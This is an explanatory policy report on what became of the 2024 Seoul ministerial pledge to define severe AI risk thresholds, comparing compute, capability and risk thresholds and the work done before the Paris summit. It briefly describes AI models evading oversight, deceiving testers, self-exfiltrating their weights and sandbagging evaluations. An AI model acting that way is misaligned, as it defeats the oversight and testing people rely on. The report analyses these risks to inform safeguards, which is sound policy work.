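# What became of the Seoul pledge by governments to define severe AI risk thresholds

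## What ministers promised in Seoul in May 2024

On 22 May 2024, at the close of a two-day AI summit in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union promised to work out the point at which the most advanced AI systems become severely dangerous. This promise, the Seoul pledge, is part of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, a political text without legal force. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, which France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, a little under nine months later. The day before the ministers met, 16 AI companies made their own promise about thresholds, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The two promises sound alike, and some press reports confused them, but they concern different levels of risk and apply to different parties.

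### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

The British government started the summit series at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China, and the EU described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. They also included narrower systems that could do harm on the same scale. Because the description depends on the most advanced models of the day, a frontier model of 2023 no longer qualifies once better ones arrive. The signatories feared "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models, deliberate or accidental, and they worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

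The harm they had in mind was mostly in the future. Ministers and experts spent the first day at Bletchley in small discussions, and the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the chairs' takeaways. The group on misuse concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for unskilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons, and that the risk would grow. The group on loss of control found existing systems fairly easy to control, but saw too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from later ones.

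The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, describes thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* as "pre-defined points above which additional mitigations are deemed necessary". A mitigation is any safeguard that lowers a risk. The OECD compares these thresholds to the number of hot days that make a heatwave and the point at which rising water becomes a flood. Setting the limit before anyone has built the model is important because people then cannot change it to suit a product that is ready to ship.

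The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a suggestion that, once a model reached certain capability thresholds, governments might presume it dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. The thresholds would work as "gates" on the way to deployment. Participants also agreed on the need for common international safety standards that scientists could measure. They left these more ambitious ideas for the summits in South Korea and France. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, chaired the discussion of what developers themselves should do, including on risk thresholds. Her summary, published by the UK Government, called company policies "just the baseline" and said they did not replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate.

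At the Seoul summit, leaders met by video on 21 May and digital ministers met in person the next day. The organisers billed it as a "mini summit" and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that the extra topics diluted the summit series. French officials had already told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at their own summit, so the ministers were handing their proposals to a host with other priorities.

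### The wording of the pledge

The summit produced several documents with similar names. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May, along with an annex on cooperation between AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The promise about thresholds appears only in the text that a larger group of ministers agreed on 22 May, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces in full in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

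The pledge comes near the end, under the heading "Way forward". Ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society groups. They want to identify the thresholds beyond which frontier AI, at any stage from design to use, poses a risk that "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They state an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France.

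Ministers used weaker language about thresholds than about other work in the same statement. They wrote "we are committed" about AI education and a good environment for innovation, and "we resolve" about supporting future scientific reports on AI risk. For thresholds they chose "plan", followed by an "ambition", and in an earlier paragraph they only "acknowledge our role", in partnership with others, in identifying them. Still, this is the one piece of work in the statement that ministers gave themselves with a date attached, and they did write of a need to turn their understanding of the risks into "empirically grounded, proactive measures". The pledge seems to be a sincere plan that ministers took care not to turn into an obligation.

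Ministers gave two examples of severe risk. One is a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. The other is a model that could evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission. They wrote "capability or propensity" for the oversight example, since the danger depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. They left out cyberattacks, which had been near the top of the list at Bletchley six months earlier.

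Ministers also did not define frontier AI, or explain how much help to a would-be poisoner counts as meaningful and what baseline to compare it with, such as the help a library already gives. Their criteria for assessing risk include a model's capabilities, its foreseeable misuse, the setting in which people deploy it and the number of people it reaches. The criteria also include "implemented safeguards", which seems to conflict with a threshold that measures risk as it would be without adequate safeguards. One can reconcile the two by first assessing the model without safeguards and then measuring how far its safeguards reduce the risk, but ministers did not set out those steps. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* said at the time that the statement "lacked specificity".

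The ministers also put no one in charge of defining the thresholds. They gave the AI safety institutes several tasks, such as sharing evaluation datasets and drawing up guidelines for safety testing, but did not ask them to draft thresholds. They named no lead country or drafting group, and scheduled no meeting to review progress before the Paris summit. The pledge therefore depended on a government deciding to take it up. The obvious candidate was the UK, whose technology secretary said that it would "continue to play the leading role".

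Public accounts of the pledge were bolder than the pledge itself. In its closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK Government said countries were agreeing for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds". The ministers' statement never calls the thresholds "shared", though that is a natural reading of a plan to identify them together. Landi (2024) wrote in The Independent article *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* that the countries would develop "an internationally recognised threshold". Computer Weekly's headline described them as setting "red lines". That phrase is misleading if a red line means something forbidden whatever the precautions, because the ministers were asking when a model would be dangerous without precautions. The law firm Freshfields kept closest to the text, writing in *Seoul Summit sees further developments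 in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) that the signatories had "set the ambition" to develop thresholds.

### Who signed

The 27 countries were Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU also signed. Freshfields observed that the signatories of most of the Seoul texts were Western-allied democracies. That is true of the ten countries behind the leaders' declaration but less so of this list, which includes Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

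Compared with the Bletchley list, the Seoul list adds Mexico and New Zealand and omits Brazil, China and Ireland. Ireland is a member of the EU, which did sign. China's absence matters much more because its companies build frontier models. According to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreements. In its release, the UK Government said only that China "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety" and that Britain looked forward to further engagement. Officials gave no reason for the missing signature. Even complete success would therefore have produced thresholds that one of the two leading AI powers had not agreed to.

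### What the companies promised the day before

The Chinese company Zhipu.ai was among the 16 firms that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul on 21 May. The others were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute of the UAE, and xAI. Zhipu.ai was the only one whose home government did not join the ministers' statement the next day.

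The commitments are voluntary, but their text, which the policy archive AGORA holds as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is a good deal more exact than the ministers'. Each company would publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it handles severe risks, before the summit in France. In it the company would:

- set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them;
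- check whether a model has crossed a threshold, and keep track of how close it is;
- describe the safeguards that keep risk below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run);
- set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can bring the risk down.

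The companies also accepted that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Ministers wrote no equivalent sentence for themselves.

### Severe and intolerable

The governments' threshold applies to a model's risk before safeguards, and the companies' threshold applies to the risk that remains after them. Suppose a new model, with no protections, can coach a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. It has crossed the line that governments were to draw, because the risk is severe without mitigation. The developer then trains the model to refuse such requests, restricts who may use it and guards the weights. If testers find that these measures hold, the remaining risk is below the company's line and the company may release the model. If the safeguards are missing, or users can talk the model out of its refusals in an afternoon, the remaining risk is intolerable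 and the company has promised not to proceed.

Donelan separated the two tasks in her closing remarks, which the UK Government release quotes. She said companies were to establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", while for countries, "we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe." "Set" is a stronger verb than the ministers' "identify", but her description of the companies' task is weaker than the company text because it mentions only release, and the text also covers development.

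One reason for governments to define severe risk, even if each company knows when it must stop, is that a company that chooses its own stopping point can choose a convenient one, and 16 companies can choose 16 different ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told reporters in Seoul that he had asked everyone he met there what safety was and had received a different answer each time. "You aren't going to arrive at consensus by the companies alone", he said, according to The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024), and he doubted that such a consensus would be the correct one. In the UK Government's press release welcoming the company commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, wanted thresholds to be interoperable, so that they would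 ensure safety "not only for the self, but also for others". In the same release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the companies' promise but added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

Under the company text, thresholds "should be defined with input from trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", and should align with any relevant international agreements those governments have joined. A list of severe capabilities backed by 27 countries would have been such an input. The timetable made this difficult, because both promises were due at the same summit and companies had to write their frameworks while the governments' proposals were at best in draft.

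### Four tests

Ministers promised to produce proposals for discussion. They did not promise to adopt or enforce limits, so it would be unfair to fault them for failing to pass a treaty by February 2025. A short paper circulated by a few governments that January would have met the literal terms of the pledge, even if every other government had rejected it in Paris. This report uses four questions to judge how far governments got, and the first two cover only what ministers promised in writing.

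1. Did governments write threshold proposals? A proposal has to name a level of risk or a capability and call it severe. A plan to study the subject does not count, and neither does a threshold that a company wrote for itself.
2. Did they table them by Paris? The ministers' deadline was the AI Action Summit, so later work can show that the idea survived but cannot show that they met the date.
3. Did the signatories share them? This rests on the plan to collaborate and on the British announcement of "shared" thresholds. A limit in one country's law fails the test, however good it is. The EU is an awkward case, since it signed as one party while five of its members (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) also signed separately. A rule for the whole EU would still leave 22 of the 28 signatories outside.
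4. Were they specific enough for a model to fail? This borrows the standard that the companies accepted on 21 May. Independent testers with the same model and the same threshold should be able to reach the same verdict, and "meaningfully assist", as it stands, would not let them.

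## Ways to define a severe-risk threshold

To turn the Seoul pledge into a threshold, governments would first have had to decide what to measure. They could count the computation used to train a model, test what the model can do, or estimate the harm it is likely to cause. Computation is the easiest to measure but only a rough guide to danger. The ministers were worried about harm, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate it.

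A month after the summit, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, compared these options in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) and looked at how other dangerous industries set their limits. The OECD later published a separate web page with almost the same title.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations above which training a model gives its developer extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded in January 2025, set it at 10²⁶. Developers above it had to notify the government before training, report who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The EU's AI Act uses a lower figure, 10²⁵.

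A threshold can be set by the amount of computation used to train a model, which developers can work out before training begins and outsiders can check. Models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more data and computation, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, so this kind of threshold uses computation as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk.

A developer with better methods can get the same ability out of less computation, so a threshold based on training computation that catches the right models this year may miss them next year. Such a threshold can also miss small, specialised tools. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues made simple changes to a model for discovering medicines, and in under six hours it generated 40,000 toxic molecules, some of which they predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations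 for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) use this case to argue for preventing misuse of models that exist today. The case also gives reason to doubt that the size of a training run can show which models are dangerous.

In a survey of 166 experts, the most divisive of 98 statements was that some thresholds should use training compute (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). The OECD and outside researchers ran the survey in autumn 2024, and respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents from companies leaned against using compute to pick out models for closer checks (−0.17 on average), while everyone else tended to favour it (0.79). Respondents widely agreed (1.20) that compute alone should not decide whether a risk is unacceptable.

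Koessler and colleagues would use a compute threshold as a first filter, to pick out models for proper testing. A compute threshold alone could not have fulfilled the Seoul pledge, because ministers had promised to identify a level of risk and the capabilities that could lead to it. But by the summer of 2024, it was the only one of the three kinds of threshold that governments had written into rules for frontier AI.

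### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold requires a developer to add safeguards before going further if its model has a specified ability. The ministers' examples, such as a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon, were rough capability thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published more detailed ones.

The term "capability threshold" has two meanings. Schuett and colleagues define it as a capability together with the safeguards that would be adequate for it. Others use it to mean the capability alone, and treat safeguards as the response to crossing the threshold. The pledge needed the second meaning, because ministers wanted to know when a model would be dangerous without safeguards.

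The cheapest way to measure a model's capabilities is with a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers. Red-teaming by specialists, such as biologists who question a model about dangerous pathogens, costs more but is more accurate. In a human uplift study, researchers give one group of people the model and another group only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results. Raman and colleagues recommend starting with a benchmark and bringing in the specialists if the score is high.

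A low test score can mean that a model lacks an ability, or that testers failed to draw it out. Some models can underperform on purpose when they detect a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Raman and colleagues therefore want red teams to have versions of the model that do not refuse requests, and to be free to retrain it or connect it to other software, as an attacker might. Experts in the OECD survey agreed that the limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and check (1.21), though company respondents were less worried than the rest.

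Even a perfect test of a model would not measure all of the danger, which also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues complain that companies mostly ask whether a capability could lead to disaster and seldom ask how likely that is, which can make their thresholds too strict. Companies may also accept far more risk in one area than in another without noticing, because thresholds for hacking and persuasion have no common unit.

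### How other industries limit risk

A risk threshold does have a common unit, because it is a limit on the likelihood and size of harm. Regulators of other dangerous activities already work with such limits, and Koessler and colleagues collected examples:

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
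| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year; acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss tunnels and fixed installations | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion per year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

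Operators whose risk falls in the wide band between Britain's upper and lower nuclear limits must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, a rule known as "as low as reasonably practicable". Many industries have copied this arrangement, though critics say it is vague and stifles innovation.

The British and Swiss limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000, so governments that wanted to borrow a figure for AI would have had little reason to prefer one over another. Yet most regulators seem to have borrowed their limits, according to Koessler and colleagues. Others looked at the risks people already accept, for example when they drive. Few weighed costs and benefits systematically. Shipping regulators, who did, calculated how much revenue aviation companies earn for each death, as a measure of benefit, and applied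 the same ratio to ships. This method would work badly for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never becomes revenue.

A regulator must also decide which harms count towards a limit. The American regulator of rocket launches used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast). It later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the previous total of 90. A narrower category needs a stricter limit, so a threshold for biological attacks alone should be lower than one covering all AI disasters combined.

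A threshold also depends on the period and area it covers. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators measure it per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues consider a period of 12 months, but a group might need several years to build a biological weapon, and its attack would then not be counted. American nuclear rules cover individual risk to people within one mile of a plant and risk to society within 50 miles. An AI model has users all over the world, so its threshold may have to cover the whole world.

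Some experts doubt that any of this applies to AI, because it changes quickly and has a short record of accidents. In a Paris summit discussion summarised by the OECD, others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

### Using a risk limit to choose a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds have several advantages over the alternatives. Like any limit fixed in advance, a risk threshold stops a company from changing its standards to suit a finished model. It also lets companies find the cheapest way to meet it, so regulators do not commit to safeguards that will soon be out of date.

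The main argument against risk thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are very poor. Few accidents have happened, so analysts rely on risk models and expert opinion. Companies know what their systems can do and governments know more about terrorists, but neither has all the information needed. A company that must stay below a limit also has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest making this harder by splitting an estimate between assessors. One would judge how much an AI model helps an attacker think of a biological weapon, another how much it helps them obtain the material, and others would assess the later stages.

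Their answer is to use one kind of threshold to choose the other:

1. A regulator or company decides how much risk is too much.
2. Analysts map the routes by which a model could cause that harm, which is called risk modelling.
3. They work out which capabilities would push the estimated risk over the limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down.
4. Those capabilities and safeguards become the capability threshold, and companies make their everyday decisions by testing for it.

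American nuclear regulators already do something similar when they use overall safety goals to decide which new requirements all plants must meet.

Because risk estimates are poor, Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should "inform, but not determine" decisions. Crossing one might oblige a company to tell its board or regulator, or to run more tests. They would let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too loose if it has good reason to distrust the estimate or the capability brings large benefits. That is sensible given the uncertainty, but it leaves the company a lot of room for the convenient reasoning that the limit was meant to prevent.

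They also call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds", since the decision involves judging how much a life is worth and how cautious to be. On this view, the first step in the list was the one governments were best placed to take after Seoul, and it does not require them to know how to test a model.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people is 0.1% a year, and releasing a new model would raise it to 0.3%. The rise is 0.2 percentage points, and 0.2% of 10,000 is 20, so the model adds 20 expected deaths a year. This is a long-run average, and in almost every year nobody would die in such an attack. If governments have set a limit of 50 extra expected deaths a year for each model, the model is within it.

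But 0.2 was only the analysts' best guess. Suppose the rise could be anywhere from 0.02 to 1 percentage point, depending on how many groups want to carry out such an attack and what is stopping them. The model would then add between 2 and 100 expected deaths a year. A developer using the best guess could release it, while a regulator using the top of the range would have to stop it. Both would be applying the limit correctly, so governments would also need a rule for which figure to use.

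When the range of estimates overlaps the limit, Raman and colleagues recommend more tests with a larger sample. This helps if the uncertainty comes from an uplift study with too few volunteers, but not much if it comes from not knowing how many would-be attackers exist.

The wide range of estimates is a problem only because the limit falls inside it. The model would exceed a limit of 1 expected death on any estimate and stay under a limit of 200 on all of them. It would probably exceed limits used in other industries. Britain considers a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for a transport accident that kills 1,000 people, and the most optimistic estimate here is 2 in 10,000 for an attack that kills 10,000. The comparison is loose, since the British limit covers transport in one country and the estimate covers a model with users everywhere. But it suggests that uncertainty makes a threshold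 hardest to apply when governments are willing to accept a fair amount of risk.

The result also depends on the starting point. If a rival's model has already raised the chance of an attack to 0.25%, the new model adds only 0.05 percentage points, or 5 expected deaths. Koessler and colleagues worry that each company could then excuse its own recklessness by pointing to its competitors. Raman and colleagues call the practice a slippery slope, especially for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once people have downloaded them.

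Testers could apply a capability threshold without estimating how many terrorists there are. Governments could say that a model crosses the threshold if novices who use it complete a laboratory task twice as often as novices who have only the internet. But nobody could tell from this rule whether the public was accepting 2 extra deaths a year or 100. If the number of would-be attackers doubled, the risk would rise but the threshold would not change.

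### Proposed limits for eight kinds of risk

Raman and colleagues, who worked at the University of California, Berkeley, published their recommendations in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. They wrote for governments as well as companies, and they went further than Koessler and colleagues by proposing actual limits. Their first draft, in November 2024, covered only capabilities that people could misuse. After discussions with experts they added slower harms to society, and ended up with eight categories. Under their proposals, a model poses an intolerable risk if, for example:

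- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** it is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific papers or technical manuals for planning and carrying out an attack.
- **Cyberattacks:** it can help to create new or highly sophisticated attacks, or changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can adapt.
- **Autonomy:** it can copy itself or smuggle out its own weights, or it substantially speeds up AI research.
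- **Persuasion and manipulation:** it makes fraud and identity theft more effective than existing methods do, or produces misinformation that causes immediate severe harm.
- **Deception:** it can substantially and persistently deceive its testers about its abilities or its safety.
- **Toxic content:** it agrees to produce illegal material, or its output has strong links to large-scale violence.
- **Discrimination:** it exceeds industry standards for bias and causes a substantial gap in outcomes between groups.
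- **Economic disruption:** it can displace a substantial number of jobs and leave large groups of people without the means to live.

Raman and colleagues want thresholds set well before the point of disaster, to leave a margin for bad estimates and failed safeguards. Anthropic's framework put its limit for weapons of mass destruction at the level of a human expert. Raman and colleagues suggest that halfway to that level may be more suitable, particularly for models that a company intends to publish openly. They also want some thresholds to ignore safeguards completely, because users can get round nearly all of them. Those thresholds are close to the severe risk that ministers described, even though the paper uses the companies' word, "intolerable".

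They think only a "substantial" gain should cross the threshold, while small gains should lead to more testing. If any detectable effect were intolerable, companies would have a reason not to look for small ones. They give a 10% gain on a single measure, such as the accuracy of an attacker's plan, as an example of an effect that testers could detect but should not treat as significant.

Five of the eight limits depend on the word "substantial" or "substantially", which the paper defines only as "something greater than detectable". Raman and colleagues say that different evaluators with the same resources should reach the same conclusion about a model, but most of their limits would not guarantee that. Their examples of more exact limits leave the percentages as x, y and z. The most definite figure is a rule of thumb for discrimination, under which a ratio of outcomes between groups from 0.8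 to 1.2 usually means no significant gap. They offer the limits as a starting point for regulators and ask for thresholds that are "good, not perfect". The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* gives similar advice for the Paris summit, saying that governments should adopt imperfect interim thresholds and keep updating them.

The two papers disagree about what to do when nobody knows how likely a harm is. Koessler and colleagues warn that ignoring likelihood makes thresholds too strict. Raman and colleagues accept that a novice's knowledge of weapons might be tolerable if the novice has almost no chance of getting the materials, but they would set a strict limit until someone shows that the chance is that low. They also think no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, whereas Koessler and colleagues think larger benefits can justify a looser limit. Governments would have had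 to settle both questions before they could agree on a numerical threshold.

### What the OECD asked and what it learned

The OECD opened a public consultation on 26 July 2024, about two months after Seoul. *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* lists the Seoul pledge among the reasons for the consultation, but overstates it by saying that 27 countries had "committed to setting risk thresholds". The OECD asked six open questions, including how useful compute thresholds are, how governments could set other kinds, and what should happen to a system that exceeds a threshold. It extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October, and 45 people took part. The expert survey was separate, and 166 of the 379 people invited took part.

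The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (1.56). They agreed almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can distort how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly rejected thresholds set by companies alone (−1.43), mildly rejected thresholds set by governments alone (−0.42), and preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They also wanted international harmonisation (1.14), which supports shared thresholds.

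On average, the experts agreed that there should be a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), but neither agreed nor disagreed that a company should be barred from releasing a system that exceeds a risk threshold (0.00). Schuett and colleagues attribute the second result mainly to distrust of current risk estimates.

The survey's organisers admit that it has weaknesses. It had no question on whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have nudged respondents towards approving of them. About 61% of respondents who gave a location were in the United States, Britain or France, so the survey is a poor guide to what all 27 countries would have accepted.

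The organisers presented early results to an OECD expert group on 14 November 2024, three months before the Paris summit. According to the OECD (2025), some members of the group wanted to separate how much risk people should tolerate, which is a value judgement, from how much risk a system poses, which researchers can study. Others thought a threshold makes sense where danger rises sharply beyond a certain point, as with speed limits, but makes less sense elsewhere.

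The full white paper came out in August 2025, six months after Paris. It reports opinions about thresholds and does not propose one.

### What risk modellers had not solved by 2026

More than two years after Seoul, researchers were still working on the estimates that a risk threshold needs. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list unsolved problems. They focused on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some cases in which people lose control of AI. They wrote that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" point to the right danger but are still too vague to enforce consistently.

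They compare two methods, which some of them helped to develop. The first breaks an attack into steps and estimates how often people attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. Experts then judge how much a model with given test scores would change each estimate, and many simulations are run to produce a range of yearly damage. The second method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link, to calculate whether a threat has crossed a chosen limit. It can include defenders' actions, but it has trouble with feedback, such as when attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other.

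There is no good way to check the results of either method. An insurer can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but the AI disasters that matter most have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Researchers can test parts of a model, for instance by comparing its estimate for one step of an attack with the results of an uplift study, but this does not show that the whole model is right.

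Most models also cover only a few of the ways things could go wrong, so their results may be closer to a minimum than a best guess. This is a serious problem for thresholds, which need an estimate of how bad things could get. In the invented example, the range of 2 to 100 deaths covered only one kind of attack, so the true total could be higher.

The numbers in a risk model also depend on each other. Five factors form ten pairs that might be related, and ten factors form 45. Most modellers assume the factors are independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from security tools. If abilities rise together, multiplying separate probabilities will tend to understate the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

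The evidence that goes into the models is also limited. Records of cyberattacks seldom show whether AI played a part. As attackers use AI more routinely, researchers will find it harder to know what attacks would look like without it, so they may lose the baseline for measuring any increase. Few experts understand both a field such as biology and how AI systems work in practice. Some researchers have used language models to imitate experts, with promising results in some studies, but this relies on the same kind of system whose risks they are trying to measure.

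The workshop also discussed who should do the work. Some participants thought developers should build the basic risk models and outside evaluators should challenge them. There was also concern about organisations that both advise and audit the same company. Others suggested following the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings together the results of many independent research groups. But governments have pressed that panel to tone down its findings, and an equivalent for AI would face pressure from companies as well.

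Jackson and colleagues expect several imperfect models to be more useful than one. Models that give different estimates of the number of deaths may still show the same safeguard helping the most. That is enough to decide where to spend money, but not whether a system has crossed a fixed limit. Jackson and colleagues think that limits governments set in advance will probably require simpler models that others can easily repeat, along with clearer procedures for using them.

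## What governments did between Seoul and the Paris summit

After Seoul, governments had a little under nine months to write their proposals. The papers that the British government, the OECD and the AI safety institutes published in that time contain no severe-risk threshold proposed by any of the 28 signatories, and they name no lead country or drafting group. A government may have circulated a draft in private. However, when the OECD and Britain's AI Safety Institute described recent threshold work for a session at the Paris summit, they listed the pledge, the OECD's survey and consultation, and company thresholds, but no government proposal.

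In related work, the OECD asked experts what they thought of thresholds, and ten signatories set up a network of institutes to test AI models in similar ways.

### British work on thresholds

Michelle Donelan had promised that Britain would lead, but she soon left office. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, called a general election on the day ministers agreed the pledge, and his party lost it six weeks later. The new Labour government kept the AI Safety Institute, which had tested 16 models by its first anniversary in November 2024.

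*Our First Year*, published to mark the anniversary, gave the fullest official account of what Britain was doing about the pledge. Oliver Ilott, the institute's director, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, wrote that they were working with industry, academics and international partners "to flesh out specific thresholds", the second of three planned steps. First, Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report would describe what AI systems could already do. Governments would then define "tomorrow's red lines", the things they did not want models to be able to do. Finally, they would agree how to track progress towards those lines and how to respond when a model came close to one or crossed it.

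Ilott and Leung made the Seoul text sound firmer than it was. They said the signatories had agreed that models should not have some capabilities without safeguards. The ministers had written only that those capabilities could pose severe risks, and that they planned to work out at what point they would do so. Ilott and Leung did not name their partners or give a date for the thresholds, and the Paris summit was less than three months away.

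By then the institute could test a model against a threshold using benchmarks, red-teaming by specialists and human uplift studies, whose participants included novices and computer science undergraduates. It gave governments the results as evidence for deciding whether to intervene, but withheld some from the public because they contained sensitive material. Ilott and Leung stressed that the tests were not "government safety certificates". Ministers could learn from the tests how much a model helped a novice, but they had not agreed on an acceptable limit.

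### The OECD's survey and expert group

The OECD did the most visible work on thresholds before Paris, but it studied them as a policy tool. None of its six consultation questions asked at what point a particular capability becomes severe. The expert survey had 13 questions, on subjects such as who should set thresholds and when to check whether a system has crossed them. Schuett and colleagues closed the survey in mid-October 2024. Respondents mostly agreed that a company should tell the public and other interested parties when its system crosses a threshold, but did not agree on what else the company should do.

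These answers could help someone write a threshold. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which heard the early results on 14 November, was one body that might have done it. One of its three co-chairs, Michael Schönstein, worked in the German chancellery, and Germany had signed the pledge. According to the OECD (2025), the group also considered three possible projects for 2025 at that meeting: AI agents, red lines in high-risk industries, and ways to design AI systems to be safe. Severe-risk thresholds were not among them, although the project on red lines came fairly close. Members mostly preferred to write scenarios of how AI might develop and affect different parts of society. Some also saw a large gap between what researchers know how to measure and what they would like to measure.

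Schuett and colleagues published the full survey results in August 2025 and still thought it "unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate". Three of the six worked for the OECD, and they had spent a year on the subject. They would very likely have known if governments had proposed thresholds in Paris.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The institutes that tested models were also well placed to work on the pledge, but leaders had set up the institutes' network through a different text, the Seoul Statement of Intent, the annex to the leaders' own declaration. In the copy published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the leaders express an ambition to develop a network that would speed up the science of AI safety. They suggest sharing information about models, monitoring incidents, and jointly creating evaluations, datasets "and associated criteria,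 where appropriate". Those criteria are the closest the leaders came to thresholds, and the ministers did not ask the institutes for thresholds the next day.

The network also left out half the pledge's signatories. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Statement of Intent and were possible members, but in September 2024 the American government confirmed Kenya as the final member for the time being, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Fourteen signatories, including India, Indonesia, Israel and Saudi Arabia, had no seat even through the EU, so the network would still have had to persuade them to accept any threshold it agreed.

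The members met for the first time in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, with the United States as chair. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from NIST, the US standards agency, lists the three topics the American hosts chose: synthetic content (such as faked images), the testing of general-purpose models, and risk assessment. The funding went to synthetic content, with governments and charities promising more than $11 million for research into problems such as fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse material. These are serious harms, but ministers had not mentioned them in their examples of severe risk. The members also hoped to bring shared principles on synthetic content to Paris.

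The network had also run its first joint test, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. The testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on general academic knowledge, multilingual ability, and its tendency to make things up. They found that small differences in method could change the results, so two governments could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed a shared threshold.

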